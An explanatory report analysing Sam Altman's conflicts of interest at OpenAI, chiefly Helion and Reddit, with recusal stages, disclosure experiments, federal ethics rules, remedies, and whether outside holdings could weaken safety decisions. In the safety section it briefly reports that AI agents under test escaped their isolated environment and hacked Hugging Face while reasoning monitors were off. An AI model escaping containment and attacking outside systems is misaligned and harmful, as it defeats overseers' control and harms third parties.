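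Ordinary savers may be exposed to OpenAI before any of this appears. The company lost $39 billion in 2025 and needs a lot of money from private investors while it waits. Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings at the University of Florida, told Marketplace that OpenAI has already raised money from mutual funds, as well as from technology companies and sovereign wealth funds. Managers of large funds can ask OpenAI about Altman's conflicts before they invest, but the savers whose money they manage will usually not see the answers. SEC staff may already have read OpenAI's draft account of his dealings, and California's attorney general can ask about them every quarter, but neither has to tell the public what OpenAI said.

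## Does recusal work when the person recused runs the company, and what are the alternatives?

A company makes a large purchase in stages. Someone proposes it, staff gather information, the two sides negotiate, managers or directors approve the terms, and someone supervises the contract afterward. An executive with a conflict of interest might withdraw from all five stages or only one, and people call both recusal.

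### What each kind of recusal covers

Suppose the chief executive who owns 10% of the supplier abstains only from the board's vote on its $100 million bid. She can still help the supplier at every other stage. She could propose buying new equipment this year, before the rival's next model is ready. While her engineers gather information, she could ask them to concentrate on speed, where the supplier's machines do well, and ignore repair costs. During the negotiation, she could tell her team to finish by the end of the month, making it harder for them to hold out for a lower price. If the machines arrive late, she could decide not to claim the penalty in the contract.

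She might have a good business reason for each of these choices, so a director looking at any one of them would have trouble telling whether her stake had influenced it.

The table compares four kinds of recusal. The column on Altman is based on his statement in court that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms."

| Stage | Abstaining from the vote | Altman's description | Staying out of negotiation and approval | Full recusal |
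|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Allowed | Not mentioned | Allowed | Barred |
| Gathering information | Allowed | Not mentioned | Allowed | Barred |
| Negotiating | Allowed | Not mentioned | Barred | Barred |
| Approving | May speak but not vote | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Supervising the contract | Allowed | Not mentioned | Allowed | Barred |

Recusal is too narrow if it covers only the company in which the chief executive has invested. If she takes no part in evaluating that supplier's bid but still decides whether a rival's machines are good enough, she can win the contract for the supplier by rejecting the rival. Her recusal needs to cover the whole choice between them.

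This is a serious problem for Altman, because he spends so much of his time at OpenAI finding energy and computing power. Someone else can negotiate with Helion. But if Altman decides how much electricity OpenAI buys from gas plants, solar farms or other fusion companies, he also affects how much it will need from Helion.

### Altman's recusals, stage by stage

Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides", as OpenAI's chief executive and as Helion's chairman, when the two companies made their 2024 agreement. But according to The Indian Express, he also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. His claim to have been recused is plausible for the negotiation and approval, and nothing public contradicts it, but it does not cover the whole decision, because he proposed the deal and supplied some of the information about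 it.

The timing weakens this criticism a little. Altman recommended Helion to the board in late 2022, and by 2024 Adam D'Angelo was the only other director left from that time. If the new board reviewed the agreement, most of its members had not been there for the recommendation.

With Reddit, Altman took part in the negotiation, so the main protection was board approval of the final terms. This is better described as independent approval than as recusal. Directors can catch a price that is clearly too high, but they can't easily see what their side gave up during the talks. Suppose a tougher negotiator would have got the license for $50 million a year, but the board receives a contract for $60 million. If Google pays Reddit about the same, the directors have no reason to object.

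Altman's recusal from the 2026 power deal seems to have been the most complete. He left Helion's board, said he would stay out of the negotiations and testified that he did not know the details of the agreement. In the same period, however, he reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion, so his recusal did not cover the whole relationship between the two companies.

Altman hasn't said publicly how the contracts will be supervised. OpenAI's right to buy Helion's electricity runs to 2035, and before then someone at OpenAI may have to decide whether to exercise it, whether to pay for power in advance, and what to do if Helion's plants are late. It isn't public who will make those decisions or whether Altman can take part.

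### The case for letting him propose deals

The law calls for approval by informed people who have no stake in the deal, but it does not require a conflicted executive to keep quiet, for good reason. Altman has followed Helion for more than a decade and probably knows more about fusion companies than anyone else at OpenAI. If he could not mention the companies he knows best, OpenAI might miss some good suppliers. He might also mention them informally anyway, whereas a formal proposal puts his interest on the record.

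The best evidence for recusal is that OpenAI refused to invest in Helion and accepted only a right to buy electricity. If the reviewers had simply done what Altman wanted, the result would have been different.

But this is only one refusal, and it was an easy one because the price was more than twice what other investors paid a few months later. A proposal at $17 billion would have been a harder test, because the staff could not have dismissed it as far too expensive. A list of every proposal involving Altman's companies, including those OpenAI accepted, would be much better evidence.

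### The case against it

A chief executive who can propose deals decides what other people spend their time on. Suppose she proposes one bad deal a year with companies she has a stake in, and the reviewers correctly reject four out of five. Over ten years, two bad deals get through. If she could not propose these deals, the reviewers would see one only when somebody without a stake thought it was worth considering.

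Even if a chief executive stays out of the review of a proposal completely, the employees who assess it still work for her, and she decides on their promotions, budgets and next projects afterward. The directors rely on what those employees write, so they may never hear the strongest doubts if the people who have them don't write them down. Some employees stayed out of the Slack channel about Helion for fear of a lawsuit, according to the Journal's article in Mint.

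Altman's defenders can fairly answer that those employees feared a lawsuit, not Altman, and that OpenAI still reached the right decision. But some of the people who were supposed to take part in the review stayed silent, and a company can't count on a review to work every time that happens.

Letting him propose deals therefore seems defensible only if people who don't depend on him assess them. The present arrangement might be good enough for a small software contract, where staff can compare prices and he has little to gain. It is much less convincing for Helion, because he owns a large stake and the company's value is very hard to check.

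### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Independent approval assumes that directors who know about a conflict will trust the executive's advice less. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Experiments suggest that disclosure can fail and sometimes makes the advice worse.

The best-known experiment is by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes how they asked 147 students to take part in a game about jars of coins. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and had to guess its value after reading an adviser's suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.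 The researchers put the pairs in one of three groups:

- The adviser earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, and the estimator knew this.
- The adviser earned more if the guess was too high, and the estimator did not know.
- The adviser earned more if the guess was too high, and a note in large type told the estimator so.

The jars held $18.16 on average. This is what happened in each group:

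| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount added to the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, raising their advice by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but by less than $2.50 on average, and their errors clearly increased. Their earnings also fell, though the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

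The follow-up paper *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied two reasons an adviser might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. He may expect the listener to discount the advice and exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about exaggerating because he has given a warning.

In the coin experiment, students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another version with 261 people, real houses in Pittsburgh and much better information. The same adviser and estimator worked together for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. Estimators discounted the advice significantly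 this time, but still not enough.

A number can influence people even when they have good reason to ignore it. Cain also describes a test in which 112 students answered questions on subjects such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers in that direction, but the warning made no significant difference. So if someone on the seller's side names a price of $35 billion for Helion, the figure may influence OpenAI's reviewers even after everyone with a stake has left the room.

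Church and Kuang (2009) got a more encouraging result in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*. They thought the coin game was unrealistic because the estimators had to rely on the advice and could not punish a bad adviser. In their experiment, 202 students played investors and advisers. If an investor refused to invest, the adviser lost a bonus. In some groups, investors could also give up 10 points to have an adviser fined 25 for bad advice.

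Without fines, disclosure did not make the advice more biased. The average bias was 15 points with disclosure and 20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When investors knew about the conflict and could also impose a fine, the bias fell to 10 points. They earned an average of 134 points, compared with 93 for investors who had neither protection. Only 15% of the investors with both protections chose to use the fine, so the threat of a fine seems to account for most of the effect.

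OpenAI's board is more like these investors than the coin-jar estimators, because it can refuse a deal and fire the chief executive. But the students' fines depended on a correct answer that the researchers knew. It may be ten years before anyone knows whether Helion was worth $35 billion, so OpenAI's directors could hardly punish Altman for recommending it at that price. They could more easily punish him for failing to disclose a stake or joining a negotiation from which he was recused.

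Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. But a doctor who takes money from a drug company may honestly believe that its drug is the best. Altman has put a large part of his fortune into Helion, so he probably believes in it too. Directors who look for dishonesty may find none and trust his judgment too much.

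Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair found in 2012 that laws in Maine and West Virginia requiring drug companies to disclose payments to doctors had little or no effect on what doctors prescribed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition can't help OpenAI's directors much, because they have only one chief executive at a time.

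These experiments suggest that a board should do more than listen to the same advice with extra suspicion. They do not show that companies should keep conflicts secret, and a director who doesn't know about a stake can't ask for a second opinion.

### What the government asks of its own officials

US federal ethics law is much stricter than usual corporate practice. It does not apply to executives of private companies, but it shows what full recusal involves.

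Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their finances. The ban covers recommending, advising and investigating as well as deciding. It also counts a spouse's interests, so an official in Altman's position could not avoid it by pointing out that his husband had made the investment in Stoke Space. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is willful.

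If an official owned a third of Helion when he asked his agency to explore a contract with the company and vouched for it, he would have a serious legal problem, even if he left before the negotiations began. He would also have to stay out of the choice between Helion and its competitors. An agency head usually signs an ethics agreement listing the companies he must avoid, and an assistant sends anything involving them to another official.

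The law also lets an agency require an official to sell an investment if recusal would keep him from work central to his position. An energy secretary who owned a third of a fusion company would almost certainly have to sell it. OpenAI's board could ask whether recusal would also keep a chief executive who spends much of his time buying energy from doing central parts of his job.

Federal officials who must sell assets to resolve a conflict can get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics. The certificate lets them postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Henry Paulson sold roughly $500 million of Goldman Sachs stock under this rule when he left the bank to become Treasury secretary in 2006. Private executives who sell to end a conflict can't postpone the tax this way.

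Agencies can also grant waivers if the official discloses the interest in advance and it is too small to be likely to affect his work. In March 2025, the White House gave one to David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, so that he could work on crypto policy. According to its memorandum, he and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments. By this standard, Altman's small stake in Cerebras might qualify, but his stake in Helion would not.

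The president and vice president are exempt from section 208. A president can't easily hand over whole areas of policy, and anyone who might decide in his place works for him. A chief executive's recusal has the same weakness, but a company has a board that can take over the decision or require him to sell the investment.

### What are the alternatives?

Each alternative deals with a different part of the problem.

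| Alternative | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestiture | The financial conflict | Tax, and perhaps a low sale price | Friendships and personal hopes for the company |
| Blind trust | Conflicts over investments the owner no longer knows about | Control over the investments | Large stakes he knows the trust still holds |
| Public register of interests | Stakes that directors and staff don't know about | Privacy | His reasons to favor the companies on it |
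| Ban on new investments in suppliers | Some future conflicts | Profitable investments he has to give up | Stakes he already owns |
| Independent committee with its own advisers | Reliance on the chief executive's staff | Fees and delay | Deals that nobody brings to it |
| Stock in the AI company | Indifference to the company's losses | A smaller share for other stockholders | Deals where he gains far more as an owner of the other company |

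### Selling the stake or putting it in a trust

Divestiture is the most complete remedy, but it can be hard to carry out. Altman's stake in Helion was reportedly worth at least $4.1 billion in June 2026, about eight times the total raised in Helion's latest funding round, so he could not sell it quickly without accepting a much lower price. If he did get $4.1 billion for the shares, which cost him $400 million, he could owe nearly $900 million in federal tax.

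The sale could also create a new conflict. The most likely buyers include large technology investors, many of whom want something from OpenAI. If one of them overpaid for the shares by 10%, Altman would receive an extra $410 million, and the buyer might expect a favor in return. OpenAI's independent directors would need to review the buyer and the price.

He could instead give the shares to a charity that he does not control. In 2024 he and his husband signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth, so this might only mean giving the shares away sooner. Or he could keep the shares and promise any further gain to charity. He would then have no financial reason to push Helion's valuation up, though he would still have one to keep it from falling.

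A blind trust would be easier to arrange, but it would do little about Altman's conflict of interest over Helion. Blind trusts work for ordinary stocks because the trustee can replace them without telling the owner, who soon no longer knows what he owns. Altman would know that the trust had started with almost a third of Helion. The trustee would struggle to sell such a large private stake, and Altman would probably learn of any sale from the news. Under the federal rules, an official with a blind trust must keep avoiding matters that affect the trust's original assets until the trustee reports that they are gone or worth less than $1,000.

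A trust would be more useful for Altman's future investments. If a trustee chose the companies without telling him, he could not favor them at OpenAI.

### Registers and bans

Senior federal officials already file public lists of their investments. They report most assets worth more than $1,000, give values in broad ranges and disclose most stock trades within 45 days. A similar register for Altman would answer the complaint of the directors who fired him in 2023, and employees could check it quickly before signing a contract.

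A company that wanted a contract with OpenAI could also use the register to find his start-ups, then buy something from one of them to please him. If only the audit committee and OpenAI's purchasing staff could see a complete list, they could still catch most of the same conflicts without giving suppliers this information. But outsiders could not check whether the committee was doing its job.

Cain warns that people may arrange their affairs to avoid the technical conditions that require disclosure, so Altman's register would have to include Hydrazine's investments and his seat on Merge's board.

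A ban on new investments in suppliers would not have prevented the most important conflicts. Altman made his large investments in Helion and Reddit in 2021, three years before either company signed an agreement with OpenAI. An effective rule would have to cover companies that might become suppliers, which for OpenAI includes much of the technology industry.

The board could instead require Altman to ask the audit committee before he makes any new investment above a certain size. The committee would probably have had questions about the Helion investment, since OpenAI's need for electricity was likely to grow. He would lose some opportunities under such a rule, and because his salary is so small, the board might have to offer him something in return.

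Banning OpenAI from dealing with companies Sam Altman has invested in would be a mistake. It would rule out good suppliers such as Stripe and Cerebras, even though his stakes in them give him little to gain from a bad contract.

### A committee that doesn't depend on him

An audit committee already oversees conflicts at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company chose Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon, to lead the committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Vince made his career at large banks and knows a lot about finance, but he has a demanding full-time job. Neither he nor most other directors can evaluate fusion technology.

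For a deal like the Helion investment, the committee would need its own engineers and bankers, who could study Helion's technology under a confidentiality agreement and compare it with other ways to get electricity. Even if they charged $5 million, that would be 1% of the money at stake. The experiments on suggested numbers are a reason for the committee to ask these advisers what Helion is worth before they learn the price Helion wants.

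OpenAI would need some of its own employees to explain how much electricity it needs. Those employees should report to the committee during the review, and the committee should have a say in their next pay decision. Altman could still propose a deal, but only in writing and only to the committee, with an estimate of how much he would gain. For the Helion investment, he would have had to write that his shares could gain about $9 billion in value.

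Committee review seems the best remedy for a large conflict that OpenAI can't remove quickly, but it is too expensive to use for every contract with a company in Altman's portfolio. For those, a complete list of his holdings and a price check by someone outside his influence would usually be enough. The committee also can't review requests it never hears about, such as one for SoftBank to invest in Helion, so the board would need a separate rule requiring Altman to report them.

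### Would stock in OpenAI help?

Altman now thinks he should have taken stock in OpenAI. A large grant would make him care more about the company's losses, but it would do little to offset his financial interest in Helion. If he had owned 1% of OpenAI, his share of its paper loss of about $280 million by June would have been $2.8 million, while his Helion shares would have gained roughly $9 billion at the proposed price. Even if he had owned all of OpenAI, the gain would have been more than thirty times the loss, so stock in OpenAI can't replace an independent review of the deal.

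Stock also doesn't address motives other than money. When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true," according to Dina. He added that he wanted to do the most interesting and impactful work in the world and to leave a mark. Someone with those motives might favor Helion to help make fusion power a reality, even after selling all his shares in it.

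A grant would also create a new conflict, because Altman would have a direct financial interest in OpenAI's profits when its directors had to weigh those profits against its mission.

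## Can outside investments pull an AI company away from its safety commitments?

Altman's deals with Helion and Reddit could have cost OpenAI money, which would mostly have hurt the company's owners. A chief executive's investments might also affect how carefully a company tests its models or whether it delays a release, and an unsafe model can hurt anyone.

No one seems to have publicly traced a safety decision at OpenAI or any other AI developer to an executive's outside holding. The Wall Street Journal's investigation of Altman's investments, which Mint carried as *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, describes deals and proposals but no such decision. This is only weak evidence that outside holdings have never influenced a safety decision, because AI developers rarely publish who argued for what before a release.

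### Who decides on safety at OpenAI

OpenAI's main safety commitment is its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do if it finds them. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, assesses each model and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

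The board oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he would have helped review his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body without him. The Decoder listed its members as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who became its chair.

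The committee has considerable formal powers. It belongs to the Foundation, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives it an effective right to approve OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's usual risk limits. According to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and had caused others by requesting more data. He also said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has published little about when or why the committee asked for those delays.

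The committee may not have enough help to use these powers well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the Group. OpenAI also hasn't published what counts as "safety and security." The term surely covers releasing a dangerous model, but it may not cover a contract for enough electricity to train much larger models, even though such a contract could affect how fast OpenAI wants to move later.

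Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone who criticizes the company this openly is unlikely to approve a release just to please Altman. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano will observe the Group's board without a vote, so his appointment seems to meet the Delaware Department of Justice's condition that at least two Foundation directors stay off that board.

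### Suppliers gain when AI companies build faster

The most common worry about Altman's energy and chip investments rests on three premises:

1. He owns a large part of Helion and small stakes in other suppliers.
2. These companies are worth more when investors expect AI developers to need more electricity and chips.
3. A pause in AI development would lower those expectations.

If all three are true, he has a financial reason to resist a pause.

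Sam Altman has a large stake in Helion, and Helion reportedly used its OpenAI contract to attract investors, so OpenAI's expected growth probably affects Helion's value. The claim that a pause in training would lower that value is weaker, because the effect depends on how long the pause lasts. Helion is not due to deliver power to Microsoft until 2028. If OpenAI stops training a model for a month in 2026, investors have little reason to think that Helion will sell less electricity in the 2030s.

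If a slowdown lasting several years made Helion worth 10% less, Altman would lose at least $410 million on a stake reportedly worth $4.1 billion in June. A 10% fall in Cerebras's share price from its first-day close would cost him less than $3 million.

Some safety work increases demand for chips. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. An investor in chip suppliers has no financial reason to oppose this kind of safety measure, and might prefer it to stopping work.

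Purchase contracts could weaken safety more gradually. Suppose an AI developer promises to pay $12 billion a year for computing power and electricity, whether it uses them or not. Each month the equipment sits idle wastes $1 billion, so managers will want any pause to be short. A chief executive who signed the contract to help a supplier he had invested in would have made later pauses more expensive, even if he took no part in decisions about models.

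OpenAI's known contracts don't fit this pattern well. Helion, where Altman has a large stake, reportedly gave OpenAI a right to buy power rather than an obligation. OpenAI committed to a very large purchase from Cerebras, but Altman owns less than 0.3% of that company.

Another OpenAI director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, has a more direct interest in rapid building. His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers, according to Not For Private Gain. A slowdown would probably hurt data centers sooner than a fusion company that has yet to sell any power. There is no public evidence that this interest has influenced his votes.

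Supporting the worry about Altman would require evidence that he opposed a pause that colleagues without such stakes wanted. The evidence would be stronger if Helion was raising money at the time. No such evidence is public. OpenAI's speed alone is not enough, because Anthropic has committed $221 billion to cloud services from Google and Amazon even though its chief executive has no known stake in an energy company. Competition alone may explain why both companies build so quickly.

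### Start-ups that use the models gain from early release

Some start-ups that Altman partly owns use OpenAI's models. If a new model improves their products, he gains when OpenAI releases it early and with few restrictions. A safety review that delays or limits the model could therefore cost him money.

This argument is fairly weak when OpenAI releases a model to everyone, because a start-up's competitors get it on the same day. A new model can also ruin a start-up by doing what its product does at a lower price. A start-up would benefit more from getting the model before its competitors or getting a version with fewer restrictions.

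Retro Biosciences, which has worked with OpenAI on redesigning proteins, is the clearest example. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical capabilities because a model that helps scientists develop drugs might also help someone make a weapon. If OpenAI had to decide how much to restrict a new model's work in biology, Retro would probably want fewer limits. Altman, as an investor in Retro, would have a personal interest in that safety decision. There is no evidence that OpenAI has ever relaxed a biological safeguard for Retro.

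OpenAI already makes similar choices about hacking. It limited access to the most powerful cyber tools in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Someone has to decide which organizations get the fuller version, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of them with the names of the people who approved each one. Such a list would help show whether Altman's companies received special treatment.

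D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee, has a smaller conflict of the same kind. His company, Quora, sells access to OpenAI's models through its Poe app, so he could gain if a model he helps to review is released early. But Poe also offers competing models, which its customers can use while they wait for OpenAI's.

### Side ventures take money and attention

If a chief executive's other ventures take up some of their time and the AI company's money, less of both may be left for safety.

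The argument that outside investments divert money from safety is weak in OpenAI's case. Altman reportedly wanted OpenAI to put $500 million into Helion, equal to about 1.3% of the company's $39 billion loss in 2025. That sum would have paid for a lot of safety research, but OpenAI didn't make the investment and might never have spent the money on safety.

Altman's attention is a more reasonable concern, because he says Helion takes much of his time. Mint reports that he has also handed over many of his managerial duties at OpenAI. A distracted chief executive could miss a warning about a model. But if he has delegated safety work to capable people, they may not need much of his time.

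The argument that outside investments pull OpenAI away from its safety commitments would be convincing if safety researchers had asked for staff or computers and the company had given those resources to one of Altman's ventures instead. The closest known case involves OpenAI's own products. In 2023 the company promised a team studying how to control superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

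The published details of OpenAI's worst known safety failure suggest poor judgment and missing safeguards, and nobody has connected the failure to an outside investment. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had on June 27 linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, according to Axios.

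### A board that doubts the chief executive about money may doubt him about safety

This argument does not require Altman's investments to have influenced any safety decision. It has three premises:

1. Directors rely on the chief executive for information about both his finances and the company's models.
2. Someone who withholds information about one is more likely to withhold it about the other.
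3. Some of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 believed that he had told them too little about his investments.

These directors would then have had less reason to trust what he told them about safety.

If a chief executive fails to disclose an investment, how much less the board should trust him depends on why he left it out. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that her chief executive is hiding something important about safety. She believes that 60% of executives who do this also fail to disclose an investment, and that 20% of honest executives fail to disclose one because they forget. When she discovers an undisclosed investment, the chance that he is hiding something about safety rises to 25%.

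An honest executive with several hundred investments might forget to list one, say, half the time. Finding an omission then raises the chance that he is not candid only from 10% to about 12%. A small start-up missing from Altman's list would therefore be weak evidence about his candor. The OpenAI Startup Fund was much harder to forget, although OpenAI has said that he never profited from it.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Shivon Zilis testified that OpenAI's board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with them (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

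*There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations. Murati runs another AI company and Zilis works for Musk's Neuralink, so both have ties to competitors or opponents of OpenAI. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes it harder to dismiss her account as an attack on him. WilmerHale's review concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's removal.

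Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence for any of the four arguments, because it concerns a safety review at OpenAI. If it is accurate, directors should check what Altman tells them about safety with the people who did the work. But her testimony is not about his investments, so selling them all would not solve the problem she described.

### Would stock in OpenAI be worse for safety?

Altman's defenders can argue that his outside wealth makes him a safer chief executive than most of his peers. He has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he gains nothing directly when a new model raises its share price. The table shows how much he and other executives would lose if a major holding fell by 10%.

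| Holding | Approximate value | Loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's Helion shares | $4.1 billion | $410 million |
| 1% of OpenAI, if Altman owned it | $8.5 billion | $850 million |
| Dario Amodei's Anthropic shares, if the seven founders own equal amounts | $21 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Greg Brockman's OpenAI shares | $30 billion | $3 billion |

The comparison probably understates the difference. A long pause at OpenAI would directly reduce its revenue and could easily cut the value of its shares by 10%, but it might hardly affect Helion. Owning a lot of company stock therefore seems to create a stronger conflict of interest in safety decisions than Altman's investments do. Amodei has pledged to give away most of his shares, which weakens his conflict.

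OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI's shareholders could lose a great deal if the company kept this promise, but Altman's Helion shares could do just as well if the other project bought Helion's electricity.

Altman told Vanity Fair that the mission would take priority if it ever conflicted with investor returns. According to Dina, when he was asked what would happen if the share price dropped, he answered, "Then it falls." It is easier to take this position if you don't own the shares.

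Diversified wealth might also weaken a chief executive's desire to win the AI race. If an unsafe model caused a financial crisis, an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies would lose money on many of them. Someone with all his money in one AI developer could gain enormously by releasing first, and could lose no more than his shares if things went wrong. But Altman's fortune is less diversified than the number of his investments suggests, because Helion makes up so much of it and tends to gain as AI grows.

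Through his shares in Helion, an energy supplier, Altman also has more to lose from an industry-wide slowdown than from a pause at OpenAI alone, an incentive that shares in an AI developer would not create. If OpenAI paused alone for a year, its shareholders could lose customers to Google and Anthropic, but those companies would still need electricity, and Helion could sell it to them. If every developer slowed down together, OpenAI would be less likely to fall behind, but demand for Helion's power could weaken across the industry.

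In September 2026, Altman publicly backed Amodei's call for AI companies to slow development, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Hits The Brakes On 2026 IPO As Altman Sounds Safety Alarm*. If he were protecting Helion, he might be expected to oppose agreements that slow everyone down. But he gave up nothing by backing the call, because his support did not bind OpenAI to build or buy any less.

### The pauses of 2026

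OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against this worry. On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, and would slow work on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face hack. Later in August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra and cyber workloads would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements, and that it would move safety research to the more secure systems first. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said the wait would last "as long as it takes," according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

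In September OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That month Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

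These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably reduced its revenue. The August pauses also came after Helion announced its funding round in June and before the September report that the round had grown. If Altman's interest in Helion strongly influenced OpenAI's safety decisions, the company would have had a reason to avoid pausing then.

OpenAI's training pauses were too short to test whether a stake in Helion influences its chief executive's decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, less than four weeks after the company said it would slow development. The company had already restarted its largest training run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. Even a chief executive who cared only about Helion could have accepted a delay of a few weeks at one company, because it would have cost him almost nothing.

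Altman also had limited freedom to refuse the pauses. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow down on Astra, and the safety committee could have intervened if he had ignored it. OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to be careful, too, after its agents hacked another company. The pauses therefore suggest that OpenAI's safety rules can work, but they are weaker evidence that Altman's investments don't influence him.

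Not For Private Gain is more critical of the rules themselves and believes OpenAI was improvising. The group points out that the framework was supposed to include safeguards for models with critical capabilities before OpenAI built one. OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework only after the hack, and then its *Path to Astra* (2026) designated a model as Critical before the update was ready.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up the chance to sell a model it had already built. But a model that fails safety tests can also cause trouble for customers, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold it back. It isn't clear how much of the decision was Altman's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the training pauses and the unreleased model as examples of pacing, with possible review by the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by the safety committee.

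The postponed listing is the weakest evidence about the influence of Altman's outside holdings. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him calling 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public. Mint reported that he later said a listing could pressure the company to put investors' expectations above safety. This is a serious reason, and the delay is costly for a company that needs so much money. But according to *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (Kanchwala), the New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face hack, that OpenAI was already considering a delay until 2027. Altman himself gave up little, since he has almost no exposure to OpenAI's share price.

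### Do the conflict rules cover safety decisions?

Most of the rules on conflicts of interest apply to contracts. If OpenAI were deciding whether to stop training for a year, neither section 144 nor Item 404 would require Altman to disclose his stake in Helion. OpenAI's unpublished conflict policy might be broader.

Even the strict federal ethics law would be hard to apply to safety decisions. It covers matters that have a direct and predictable effect on an official's finances. A contract with Helion would clearly qualify. A pause in training might lower demand for electricity some years later, but that effect is probably too uncertain to qualify.

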